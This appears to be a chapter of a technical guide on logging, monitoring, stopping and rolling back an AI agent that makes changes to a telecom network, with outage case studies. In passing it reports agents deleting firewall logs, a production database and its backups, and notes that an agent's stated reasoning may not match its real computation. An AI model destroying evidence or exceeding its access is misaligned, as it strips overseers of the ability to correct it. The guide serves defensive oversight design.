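Engineers at the hypothetical operator approve only 20 of the agent's 200 daily changes. To catch mistakes in the other 180, they need a record of what the agent did and a way to notice harm soon after it starts. Logging provides the record, which engineers can use to reconstruct an event days or months later. Monitoring means checking measurements as they arrive, while there is still time to act on them.

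An operator needs both logging and monitoring. Without monitoring, engineers would learn from customers that a hundred cells are down, and they need the log to tell which of the past hour's eight changes to undo. Log entries can arrive a minute late as long as none are missing, whereas monitoring has to be quick but can use a sample of the data.

### A minimum log record

The table describes the tilt change from the 02:40 outage, with invented details. ASD's ACSC recommends recording prompts, tool calls, decisions, actions and the information the agent retrieved. A network operator also needs a record of the network's state before and after each change. Without it, engineers can't tell whether the change helped or what to restore.

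| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | 02:41:07, run 8814, step 6 | Puts the action in order with events elsewhere |
| Agent and version | Repair agent 3.2, with the versions of its model and instructions | Lets engineers rerun the same agent |
| Requester | Monitoring system, under outage ticket 20417 | Shows whose authority the agent acted on |
| Inputs read | The alarm, the site's power reading, four neighbours' settings and one technician's ticket | Shows what could have influenced the agent, including injected text |
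| Tool and arguments | Set tilt of cell 1187 from 6 to 4 degrees below the horizontal | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Permission decision | Allowed under version 17 of the policy; first of five cells for this ticket | Shows which rule let the request through |
| Approval | None needed (automatic class) | Names the approver where there is one |
| Result | Controller accepted the command at 02:41:09 | Separates a request from a change |
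| Network state before | Tilt 6 degrees; 0.4% of calls dropped | Gives the setting to restore |
| Network state after | At 02:56, tilt 4 degrees; 0.5% of calls dropped; 140 more phones connected | Shows whether the change worked |

The log needs a separate, later entry for the state after a change, because coverage takes time to settle. The system should read the tilt from the antenna itself, because a controller may accept a command that a jammed motor never carries out, and an agent that relied on the controller would wrongly report success.

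For a route change, the approval field would hold the engineer's name, the preview shown on the screen and how long the engineer spent on it. The log also has to include refused requests and actions that change nothing. If the agent that handles complaints leaks a phone number through a web search, the only traces may be a database read and the search.

All systems that contribute to the log must agree on the time. If a router's clock is eight minutes slow, a fault on it may appear to have started before the change that caused it. If changes happen every seven minutes, engineers might then blame the previous one. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) legally require organisations in India to synchronise their systems' clocks with national time servers or an equally accurate source.

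Most of the record should come from outside the agent. The gateway can log each request, the policy decision point can log each decision, and the equipment can log each command. ASD's ACSC recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. At the invented operator, a command in a router's log with no matching entry in the gateway's log would mean someone had bypassed the gateway. A request at the gateway with no matching run of the model would suggest a stolen token.

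ASD's ACSC warns that long reasoning chains produce very large and repetitive logs. If each change leaves 2 megabytes of records, this agent's logs for 13 months would come to about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Finding the few lines that matter is harder than storing the logs, so the fields in the table should have a fixed format that engineers can search.

### Protecting the log from the agent and from intruders

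An agent must not have write access to its own log, or it could destroy the evidence of its mistakes, much as the patching agent deleted the firewall logs.

The rule needs refining because some of the record, such as the text the model generates, exists only in the agent's environment. The agent's software can send this text to a collector that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. The collector should label these entries as coming from the agent, since a hijacked agent could still submit false ones.

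An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to edit the collector's files directly. Chained hashes reveal such edits. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to find other data with the same hash. The collector calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

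*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

If an intruder changes the tilt in entry 57 from 4 degrees to 5, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the intruder replaces that hash too, hash 58 no longer matches, because the collector calculated it from the original hash 57. Deleting entry 57 also causes a mismatch at hash 58.

However, an intruder who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash from 57 onwards. The operator can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a system controlled by someone else, such as its auditor. The recalculated chain won't match that copy, but entries made since the last copy remain unprotected. Hourly copies leave about eight of the agent's changes unprotected, and copies every five minutes usually leave no more than one.

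*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records at every stage of an agent's work. A manager at the security company Sophos went further in Financial Express and called for tamper-resistant logs. A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. It shows that someone changed an entry but can't recover the original. To recover it, the operator needs a second copy on storage that doesn't allow overwriting, though neither measure helps if the entry was false when first written.

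### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they make a request, and the log should include it. If the agent writes that a site has lost power but the log shows that it never checked the power reading, an engineer can spot the likely error in seconds. ASD's ACSC recommends automatic checks for differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it does.

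An agent's stated reasoning does not prove why it acted. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the request. Qi and colleagues note that explanations that don't match how an agent reached its decision can make people trust it too much.

Engineers can get better evidence from an experiment. If they suspect that a technician's ticket caused a bad antenna tilt, they can run the same version of the agent on the saved inputs in a test environment, 20 times with the ticket and 20 times without. If the agent requests the tilt in 18 of the runs with the ticket and 2 of the runs without it, the ticket almost certainly influenced it. One run of each would show little, because the agent can act differently on identical inputs. The experiment requires the exact model version, so an operator that rents its model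 should ask the supplier how long old versions will stay available.

### How long to keep the log

The legal minimum retention period varies between India, the UK and the EU. CERT-In's directions set the Indian period, and the UK Government's *The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022*, as originally made, set the British one. Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act, as summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sets the European one.

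| Rule | Minimum period | Logs it covers | Who must keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In's directions | 180 days | Logs of all information and communication systems, kept in India | Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies |
| EU AI Act | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | Logs the system generates automatically, where the deployer controls them | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems |
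| UK regulations | 13 months | Records of access to security critical functions, including access beyond a person's permission, and data for alerts on manual changes | Providers of public networks and services |

The rules also differ in what they cover. Which logs an Indian organisation needs depends on its sector, according to the law firm Linklaters, although official guidance gives examples such as firewall logs. The EU minimum applies only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. In the UK, a security critical function is one likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a material part of it, so a core router's filter clearly qualifies but the tilt of one antenna probably doesn't.

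The UK regulations also require immediate alerts for all "manual" changes to these functions. It would be safer to send alerts for an agent's changes too, even if they arguably aren't manual, because an agent is less predictable than a script. If the invented agent makes ten route changes a day, that adds only ten alerts.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, at least 182 days later. An affected organisation that deleted its logs after 180 days would have had no record of the incident left in them to investigate. Keeping logs for 13 months would have been enough, and would also let engineers compare one winter's storms with the last, but it means storing more private data.

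### The conflict with confidentiality

A log that copies everything an agent reads will soon contain customers' personal data. Technicians' tickets may include phone numbers and addresses, and the agent that handles complaints reads location records. Telecom operators generally have a legal duty to keep communications confidential, and logging this data carelessly could breach it.

The UK regulations classify the content of a signal, meaning the message it carries, as sensitive data. They also forbid operators to store tools for real-time network monitoring or content analysis in listed countries, or to let anyone access the tools from there. An operator that buys monitoring software therefore has to check where the supplier's support staff work.

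Security logging can also turn into surveillance of customers. Telecoms Tech News reports that a draft of the UK regulations included a plan to log records about internet users, and that internet providers objected to the more intrusive parts. The final monitoring rule concerns access to critical functions. Separate UK notices require some operators to retain customers' communications data, and the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, audited the security of all those operators in its 2022–23 cycle. Agent logs are a different kind of record, but they need similar protection if they contain subscriber data.

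Qi and colleagues recommend redacting personal information where necessary. The invented operator could put only the fixed fields and a hash of each input in its main log. It would keep the inputs, with names and numbers masked, in a separate encrypted store and delete them after 60 days unless an investigation needed them. Deleting the inputs would not break the hash chain, which never contained them. But engineers could not rerun the agent on deleted inputs, and India's 180-day rule may not allow deletion that early.

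The operator should mask phone numbers in the log with a hash that depends on a secret key, and keep the key away from people who read it. An ordinary hash is not enough because there are so few possible phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and look for a match.

### Signals about the agent and about the service

Monitoring can track what the agent does or how well the network serves customers. The table gives examples of both.

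| Signal | What it may reveal | When it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent:* a tool it rarely uses | An attack or a change in behaviour | A new kind of fault needs that tool |
| *Agent:* number of changes per ticket | A loop, or an attacker making extra changes | One large outage needs many repairs |
| *Agent:* refused requests | An agent straying from its task | The policy is too tight, or an attacker stays within it |
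| *Service:* dropped calls near a changed cell | A bad tilt or power setting | A crowd or bad weather |
| *Service:* failed emergency calls | A routing fault that endangers lives | Too few calls to judge, especially at night |

Warning signs in an agent's behaviour can appear before any harm occurs. If the agent requests a higher alarm threshold five times and the gateway rejects each request, engineers can investigate before any customer loses service. But these signs don't show whether a permitted change was right. ASD's ACSC also warns that detectors tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity.

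Service signals detect harm from any cause, including a stolen token, but only once customers are losing service, and they don't identify the cause. Because the agent makes a change every seven minutes, almost every network fault will start shortly after one, so timing alone is poor evidence that the agent caused it. Engineers should check whether service worsened more on the cells the agent changed than on similar cells it left alone.

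The normal level for each signal, like the hourly limit on changes, has to allow for storms, though changes per ticket should stay fairly steady even during a storm. The agent must not be able to alter the measurements or the alarm thresholds.

### Exposure: how many changes the agent makes before anyone notices

ASD's ACSC notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Exposure, the number of harmful changes an agent can make before someone stops it, shows how much this matters. In the worst case every change is harmful, and then:

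*exposure = rate of change × detection delay*

The hypothetical agent makes 200 changes a day, or about 0.14 a minute. If detection takes 15 minutes, it makes about 2 changes in that time. An agent that makes 20 changes a minute would make 300. The time engineers take to halt the agent after the alarm adds to the delay.

Much of the delay in noticing a fault may come from the measurements. If cells report dropped calls every 15 minutes, a fault that starts just after one report won't show up until the next one. The monitoring software then has to process the report, and an engineer has to read the alarm.

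The operator can reduce exposure by detecting faults sooner or by slowing the agent down. To stop the faster agent after five changes, the operator would have to detect the problem within 15 seconds, which is unrealistic if a person has to judge the alarm. The sample policy's limit of 20 changes an hour would also keep the total to five if detection took 15 minutes, however fast the agent could work. But exposure is the number of changes, not the number of customers affected, so the operator needs a lower limit for route changes than for tilt changes.

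### Why most alarms can be false

Faster detection usually means more false alarms. Suppose other controls have reduced bad changes to 1 in 200, and a detector flags 90% of the bad changes and 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 50 are bad, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 good ones, so only 45 of the 244 alarms, about 18%, are real.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the volume. At 200 changes a day, the operator gets about five alarms, one of them real, and an engineer can look into each. At 20 changes a minute, it gets about 700 alarms a day, or one every two minutes. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. Engineers who find four false alarms for every real one may also start to assume the next alarm is false.

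Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every bad change, only 20% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 69%. An easier option is to run a second check on each flagged change, for example by comparing the cell with its neighbours. If the second check has the same error rates as the detector and makes its mistakes independently, 91% of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together miss about 10 of the 50 bad changes instead of 5. The operator might accept that for antenna tilts, but for routes it would be better to investigate every alarm from the detector.

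### The Optus failure of September 2025

A failure at the Australian operator Optus shows how a serious fault can escape monitoring, although it involved no AI agent. On 18 September 2025, engineers from Optus's contractor Nokia were upgrading 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. For the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls automatically took another path, but emergency calls did not. This account comes from Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a commentary on the independent review that Kerry Schott led for the Optus board.

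During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls from the affected areas failed over almost 14 hours, according to the review cited in Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*. The Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* links the failure to three deaths, but Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports two.

Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to learn of the Triple Zero failure. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that ordinary calls were connecting and national call volumes showed no warning signs, according to Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure*. A customer contacted the company at about 1:30 pm, and South Australia's police did so 20 minutes later.

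Optus did monitor emergency calls separately, but only as one national figure, so a regional failure didn't stand out. The invented operator could have the same problem. If a bad route cuts off 100 of its 4,000 cells, national traffic falls by about 2.5%, which might pass for an ordinary daily fluctuation. If those 100 cells are all in a region of 200, traffic there falls by half. The operator also has to count emergency calls separately, because at Optus even a regional count of all calls could have looked normal.

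Rue said that no alarm had indicated failing emergency calls. The review found that a Nokia alert and an Optus alert went off during the upgrade. This does not necessarily contradict Rue, since an alert about equipment need not mention emergency calls. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had caused a false alarm. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the upgrade afterwards also missed a rise in failed calls.

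The review blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the procedure Nokia had chosen and reviewed, and that alerts during such work are often ambiguous. It criticises the review for not asking why ignoring the alerts seemed reasonable at the time. For designing a monitoring system, that question is more useful than blaming carelessness, because even careful engineers can misread an ambiguous alert.

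When an agent makes changes all day, there is always a recent change that could explain an alert, so engineers can't easily tell a fault from an expected effect. Before each change, the gateway could list the alerts it should cause and how long each should last. Engineers could then treat an alert as a fault if it wasn't on the list or lasted longer than expected.

Optus's records were also inadequate at first. At 2:52 pm, the company told the government that its reporting showed 10 calls might have been affected, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Optus email chain* (2025). The department learned the full impact only at about 3:30 pm the next day. An operator needs an accurate count quickly so it can check on the callers and meet its incident reporting duties. In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches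 of two emergency-call obligations. That figure counts alleged breaches rather than calls.

With a 13-hour delay, the invented agent could make 108 changes before anyone noticed. An agent making 20 changes a minute could make 15,600 in that time, almost four for every cell in the network.

A simple regional alarm would probably have caught the Optus fault much sooner. Suppose the alarm sounds when at least five of the last ten emergency calls fail. The affected areas averaged about 43 emergency calls an hour, so ten calls would take about 14 minutes, or 42 minutes at a third of that rate overnight. With three quarters of calls failing, any ten calls have a 98% chance of setting off the alarm. If 2% of calls normally fail, independently of one another, that chance is less than one in a million, which means a false alarm less than once every three years.

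This alarm is too slow where emergency calls are rare. A region with two a day would take five days to reach ten. Engineers could instead place a test call after each change to equipment that carries emergency calls. But Surfing Complexity notes that Australian rules require operators to minimise non-genuine emergency calls. An operator there should therefore agree on the tests with the regulator and the emergency call service first.

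## Stopping an agent and undoing its changes

When an alarm turns out to be real, engineers have to stop the agent and then repair what it has changed. Stopping the agent only prevents further changes. If it has cut off a hundred cells with a bad route, they will still be without service after it stops.

### Ways to stop an agent

Engineers can step in at several points between the model and the equipment.

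| Method | What it stops | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the gateway | New changes, while the agent can still read alarms | Commands the equipment has already accepted |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Requests from the agent and from anyone who copied its token | Helpers that hold tokens of their own |
| Cut the connection | All traffic from the agent's environment | A thief using a copied token elsewhere |
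| End the process | The agent's software on one computer | Other copies of the agent, and the thief |

Wu describes the last three methods as borrowed from general infrastructure. They can be effective, but ending a process keeps no record of what the agent was doing and can't block one kind of action while allowing the rest. A pause at the gateway avoids both problems. The hypothetical operator could block route changes, let antenna tilt changes continue, and leave the agent's environment intact for investigators. If engineers suspect an attack, they should pause the agent first because that is quickest, then revoke its credentials and cut its connection.

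None of these methods cancels a command already stored on the equipment. If the agent has scheduled a route change on a router for 03:00, the router will still make it after an engineer ends the agent's process at 02:50. The gateway should therefore hold scheduled changes itself and discard them when someone presses stop.

### Why the stop can't depend on the agent

Telling the model to stop has the same weakness as writing access limits into its instructions. The model may finish its repair before stopping, and the message won't reach a thief who is using a stolen token.

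Agent frameworks are the software kits that developers use to build agents. According to Wu, their pause functions are part of the framework's code, and someone outside the framework has no standard way to order a stop and get a guaranteed response. Microsoft's Agent Control Toolkit has a kill switch, but whether it works across different frameworks is unproven.

An operator can test its stop control by replacing the agent with a script that ignores all messages and sends one harmless request a second. An engineer presses stop and counts the requests that still get through. If four get through, the stop took about four seconds. An agent that makes 20 changes a minute would make one or two in that time.

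Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. A mistaken stop usually does little harm, since the agent in the invented example makes only eight or nine changes an hour and engineers can make the urgent ones themselves. No agent should be able to lift a stop. Restarting the agent should require a named manager, who must first find out what went wrong.

Monitoring software can also stop the agent, for example when emergency calls start to fail in a region where the agent has just changed a router. But an attacker could use a stop command to delay repairs during a storm, so the system must authenticate the sender of each one and log it.

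### Stopping halfway through a change

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents for network operations, warns that a change can be unsafe while it is under way even if its final state is correct. Suppose an agent uses two commands to move the traffic of a hundred cells from a failing link to a healthy one. The first command removes the old route, and the second adds the new one, normally a second later. If someone stops the agent between the two commands, all hundred cells lose service until an engineer steps in.

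Adding the new route before removing the old one closes this gap, but some changes have no safe order. For example, a radio unit that loses power while writing new software to its memory may not start again.

The gateway therefore has to treat related commands as one change. When someone presses stop, it refuses new changes and either reverses or completes the current one. Reversing is the better default, because the change itself may be the reason for the stop. Completing makes sense when the change can't be reversed and leaving it half done is worse than the state before or after it, as with the radio software. Engineers should decide in advance which to do for each type of change. After a stop, the gateway carries out the remaining commands from the approved plan without consulting the agent, which may be under an attacker's control.

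### A safe state for the invented network

For many machines, the safe state is off. A phone network can't use that definition because people need it for emergency calls. The hypothetical operator could define its safe state by four conditions:

- Every router and cell runs either its saved configuration or one that has passed a health check.
- Emergency calls connect wherever a site is on the air.
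- Engineers can reach the equipment over the management network.
- Neither the agent nor its helpers can change anything, and no command is waiting.

A network in this state may still have faults, such as the site that failed at 02:40, but engineers can repair them without the network changing while they work. They also need a list of the agent's open tickets and temporary changes. For example, the agent tilted a neighbouring antenna up to cover for the failed site. With the agent stopped, someone has to tilt it back down after the repair, and they will know to do so only if the change is on the list.

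### Restoring the agent and restoring the network

Restoring an earlier version of an agent, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends, does not reverse the changes the agent has already made to the network. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls for separate procedures to compensate for an agent's external effects where its tools can have serious consequences.

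Restoring only the agent can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, then crashes because a service Bob controls sends it a malformed reply. The operator rewinds the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again under a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a second transaction. In the invented network, a rewound agent might open a second ticket and send two technicians to the same site.

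If engineers restore only the network, the agent's memory may still contain the false diagnosis or injected instruction that caused the bad change, and the agent may repeat it. Engineers should stop the agent, restore the network, clear or restore the agent's memory, and have the agent read the network's current settings before it resumes work.

Restoring every device from last night's backup would also erase the day's good changes, including those made by engineers. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that follows it into each system it touches, so that software can reverse one task without undoing another agent's work. Even then, the software has to check for later changes. Suppose the agent lowered cell 1187's tilt setting from 6 degrees to 4 at 02:41, and an engineer set it to 5 the next morning. Restoring it to 6 would overwrite the engineer's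 decision. The gateway should restore a setting automatically only if it still has the value the agent gave it, and refer any others to an engineer.

### What an operator can undo

An action is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier state, as with a change to antenna tilt. When the operator can't restore that state, another action may still compensate for some of the harm. For example, if an agent wrongly texts 5,000 customers that their service will be off tonight, the operator can't unsend the messages but can text a correction. An action is irreversible if no later action can repair the harm, as when an agent sends a subscriber's location to a stranger.

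The same change can fall into more than one class. An engineer can correct a bad route, but cannot recover an emergency call that failed while the route was in place. The speed of a reversal therefore matters, as well as whether the operator can reverse the change at all.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint, plus a compensating action for each outside effect since then, where such an action exists. If an agent has made changes *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃*, the safest sequence is usually the reverse one:

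*undo = a₃⁻¹, then a₂⁻¹, then a₁⁻¹*

The order in which engineers undo an agent's changes matters because later changes may depend on earlier ones. If the agent added a backup route and then removed the main one, engineers need to restore the main route before they remove the backup. If any change has no inverse action, the rollback is incomplete.

Reversibility also depends on who is trying to reverse the action. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Gym staff may have been able to put the customer back, but they would have needed to know the customer's old place in the queue. An operator should therefore count an action as reversible only after someone has reversed it using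 the access and records available during an incident. The operator should require human approval for all other actions or prohibit the agent from taking them.

### A protected change, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes at 03:00 to move the traffic of a hundred cells to another link, and an engineer approves. The gateway then makes the change in stages:

1. It reads the router's current configuration and saves a copy that the agent can't alter. If this differs from the configuration in the engineer's preview, the gateway abandons the change.
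2. It locks the configuration so that nobody else can edit it at the same time.
3. It moves five of the hundred cells. This is a canary change, one made first on a small part of the network and extended only if measurements stay normal. The router starts a timer and will restore the old configuration unless it receives a confirmation.
4. The gateway runs a health check. It tests whether the five cells carry traffic, whether a test call connects and whether engineers can still log in.
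5. If the check succeeds, the gateway confirms the change over a new connection. If not, it sends no confirmation and the router restores the old configuration.
6. The gateway waits for a full report on dropped calls, then repeats the process with 25 more cells and finally with the other 70.

The agent's language model proposes the change, but checks, authorisation, staged rollout and rollback all happen outside the model, as *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) recommends.

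The timer in step 3 is a confirmed commit, an optional feature of NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment (Enns, 2011, *NETCONF Protocol*, RFC 6241). The passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) requires the device to reverse the change if no confirmation arrives by a deadline, 600 seconds by default. Because the router does this itself, the rollback restores access after the deadline even if the change has locked everyone out (Juniper, *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*). Old equipment without this feature has a serious limitation, because a gateway would have to send the reversal and would be locked out too.

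Cutting the connection can also reverse a change. If the session that sent the change ends early, the router must restore the old configuration, unless the sender marked the change as persistent. *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (Kent, 2019) explains that engineers can abort a persistent change only by letting the timer run out or sending a cancel command. Engineers need to know which mode their gateway uses before they cut its connection in an emergency.

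The ten-minute default is shorter than the 15 minutes between the cells' reports on dropped calls, so the health check in step 4 has to use tests that give a result within minutes. The operator could set a longer timer, but engineers who lost access would then wait longer to regain it. It is safer to wait for the reports in step 6, when the router is already known to be reachable. The first full 15-minute reporting period after the change may end up to 30 minutes later, so the two waits between stages can take up to an hour in total.

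A canary change reliably reveals only large faults. If the new route cuts off the five cells, the test call fails at once. But suppose the route doubles the share of dropped calls from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the five cells carry 50 calls during the check. The chance of seeing at least one dropped call is 33% with the fault and 18% without it, so seeing one or none is weak evidence either way. Five cells also can't show whether a hundred would overload the new link, so the gateway extends the change in stages and measures the load at each one.

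### Research on undo for agents

Some agents that repair computer systems can undo their changes. STRATUS, a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, divides detection, diagnosis and repair among several agents and can restore a safe state if a repair fails. On two benchmarks for operations agents, its repairs succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as those of earlier agents, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field. Undo may have helped by letting the agent try a second repair without the damage from the first, but the benchmarks compared whole systems, so they don't isolate its effect.

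Undoing an agent's changes can be very fast when software controls everything the agent touches. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a staging area and can discard them as a group. In 15 trials with scripted failures, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. These trials reversed changes to files, though. In a telecom network, an antenna motor needs time to move, and customers' phones need time to reconnect.

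Recovery is harder when the agent doesn't know whether its action took effect, for example because the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retry often repeat actions that have already succeeded. A wrapper that checked the outside system before allowing a retry reduced this repetition. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures recovery separately from skill at the task, also found severe duplication after lost replies. Its main tests covered only 12 independent groups of tasks and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so its error rates may not apply to stronger models. Stronger models still face the underlying problem, because they too can't tell from a missing reply whether the action succeeded.

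*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't happen, if repeating the action has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. The invented operator can meet the second condition by having the gateway accept only absolute values. Setting a tilt to 4 degrees twice still gives 4 degrees, but lowering a 6-degree tilt by 2 degrees twice gives 2 degrees.

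*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents and found some form of rollback in only 27. Even fewer covered rollback of outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion. Planarian, one system that attempts this, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. An operator therefore can't count on buying an agent with a complete undo function and will have to build much of it into the gateway and the equipment.

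### AT&T: the change took two hours to reverse, the service twelve to restore

Two human-caused outages show how much can go wrong after someone decides to roll back a change. On 22 February 2024 at 2:42 am, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the live network. Three minutes later, every device lost voice and 5G data service. The US Federal Communications Commission's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) counts more than 125 million affected devices and over 25,000 blocked calls to emergency centres.

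AT&T took close to two hours to roll back the change, but at least 12 hours to restore full service. Once the faulty equipment was out of the network, all the disconnected phones tried to register again at once, sending far more requests than AT&T's systems could handle. Registrations returned to normal only at 12:30 pm, and some calls kept failing after that.

If each of the invented operator's 4,000 cells serves 1,000 phones and its systems can register 500 phones a second, reconnecting all four million takes at least 2 hours and 13 minutes. Phones that fail and try again will make it longer. If only a hundred cells go down, their 100,000 phones can reconnect in a little over three minutes. The difference is a strong reason to limit how many cells one change can affect, even if the operator can reverse the change quickly.

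AT&T's outage also involved an automatic stop that was too broad. The configuration error triggered a protect mode that disconnected every customer to keep the fault from spreading. The FCC found that suitable controls on the next piece of equipment downstream would have prevented the outage. An automatic stop for an agent should block the agent's changes without interrupting customers' traffic.

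### Rogers: engineers could not reach the routers

On 8 July 2022 at 4:43 am, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers removed a filter from a distribution router, which connects customers' access networks to the core. A flood of routing data overloaded the core routers, and the core began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. This account comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator.

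Rogers' management network ran over the same core that had failed, so engineers couldn't log in to the routers or read their error logs. The company had to send people to the sites. Staff also relied on Rogers phones to talk to one another, and the company didn't send SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites for nearly five hours.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Technicians at first concentrated on the core routers rather than the distribution routers, and because several changes had gone in that night, it was hard to decide which to reverse. An agent that makes changes all day creates the same difficulty. If service collapses and the cause isn't obvious, the invented operator could reverse all of the past hour's eight or nine changes, newest first, before it investigates. It would lose some good changes, but engineers can make those again. This works only if all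 of those changes are reversible and engineers can still reach the equipment.

Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on the routers, and Xona Partners considers it unclear whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. With a ten-minute timer, rollback would have restored the filter about eight minutes after the core began to fail. A canary change on one router might also have given its warning too late, because the effects could spread through the core before anyone finished a health check. A limit on the amount of routing data that core routers accept could have prevented the failure, and Rogers has since added such protection. Such limits work whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

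Earlier successes had also made the change look safer than it was. It was the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade that Rogers first rated as high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, the company's risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Low", which removed the requirement for extra approvals and lab tests. An agent that made 200 successful antenna changes a day could get a low rating very quickly, although those successes would be almost no evidence that its first change to a core filter was safe.

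### Separate backups, separate access and rehearsal

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup. The PocketOS agent deleted both the company's production database and its backups. IT Brew doesn't explain how the company stored the backups, but the agent evidently had enough access to delete them.

The hypothetical operator's gateway can add copies of router configurations to a store, but nobody should be able to delete a copy for, say, 30 days. At least one set of copies should be on a system with separate administrators. The operator needs several generations of backups because it may not notice a bad filter for three days, and by then the last three nightly copies contain it too. It also needs the change log so that engineers can reapply the good changes made after the restored copy was taken.

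Management access must keep working when the network it manages fails. Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network, with backup connections from other companies to its operations centre and remote sites. The invented operator's stop control, saved configurations and recovery instructions should all be reachable through a separate network like this. The agent must not have permission to change that network, because one bad command could then disable both the main network and the means of repairing it.

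Engineers also have to practise. Xona Partners advises operators to simulate outages to find weaknesses in their networks and procedures. It takes Rogers' lack of backup links as a sign that the company had not thoroughly tested its disaster plan. Written advice alone didn't prevent the AT&T outage. A later FCC notice reminded operators of best practices for managing changes, all of which had existed for almost a decade or more.

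In a useful rehearsal, an engineer who didn't write the instructions stops the agent, restores a router from the separate backup and brings the test network to its safe state, without using the operator's own phones or main management connection. The operator should record separately how long it takes to stop the agent, reverse the change and restore service, and set a maximum for each. Restoring service is the hardest to rehearse because a full test would disconnect customers. Instead, the operator can send simulated registrations to a test copy of the system, raise the rate until the system fails, and then set the live network to reconnect phones in groups below that rate. Rogers limited registrations during its recovery, as it had learned to do from an outage in April 2021, and its phones reconnected more smoothly as a result.

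## Testing and staged release: the evidence needed before an agent goes live

Before releasing an agent, an operator has to test separately whether it does its task well enough and whether the controls work when it doesn't. If the agent never makes a bad request in testing, the gateway has nothing to refuse, so the test doesn't show that the gateway works.

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for network agents, sorts test runs into four outcomes. In a clean success, the agent completes its task and harms nothing else, while in a dangerous success it completes the task but damages another service. A failure can also be clean or destructive. Suppose the invented operator tests two agents 1,000 times each. One completes 92% of its tasks but damages another service in 25 runs, while the other completes 80% and damages nothing. The second is the better choice for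 a phone network because engineers can handle the faults it leaves unresolved.

Test results should also include blocked requests, because a blocked attempt counts against the agent even though it shows that the control worked. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, counts both attempts at forbidden operations and actions outside the faulty part of the system.

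### A test for each control

The script that tests the stop control can also test most of the other controls, if it uses the agent's identity and makes the worst requests engineers can think of. The table gives one test for each control, with invented limits. All the tests run on a test network.

| Control | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | Request a 6-degree tilt, a sixth cell under one ticket and an unapproved route | The gateway refuses and logs all three |
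| Isolation | Try an outside address, an unlisted name and a direct login to an antenna controller | Nothing connects, and an alarm sounds |
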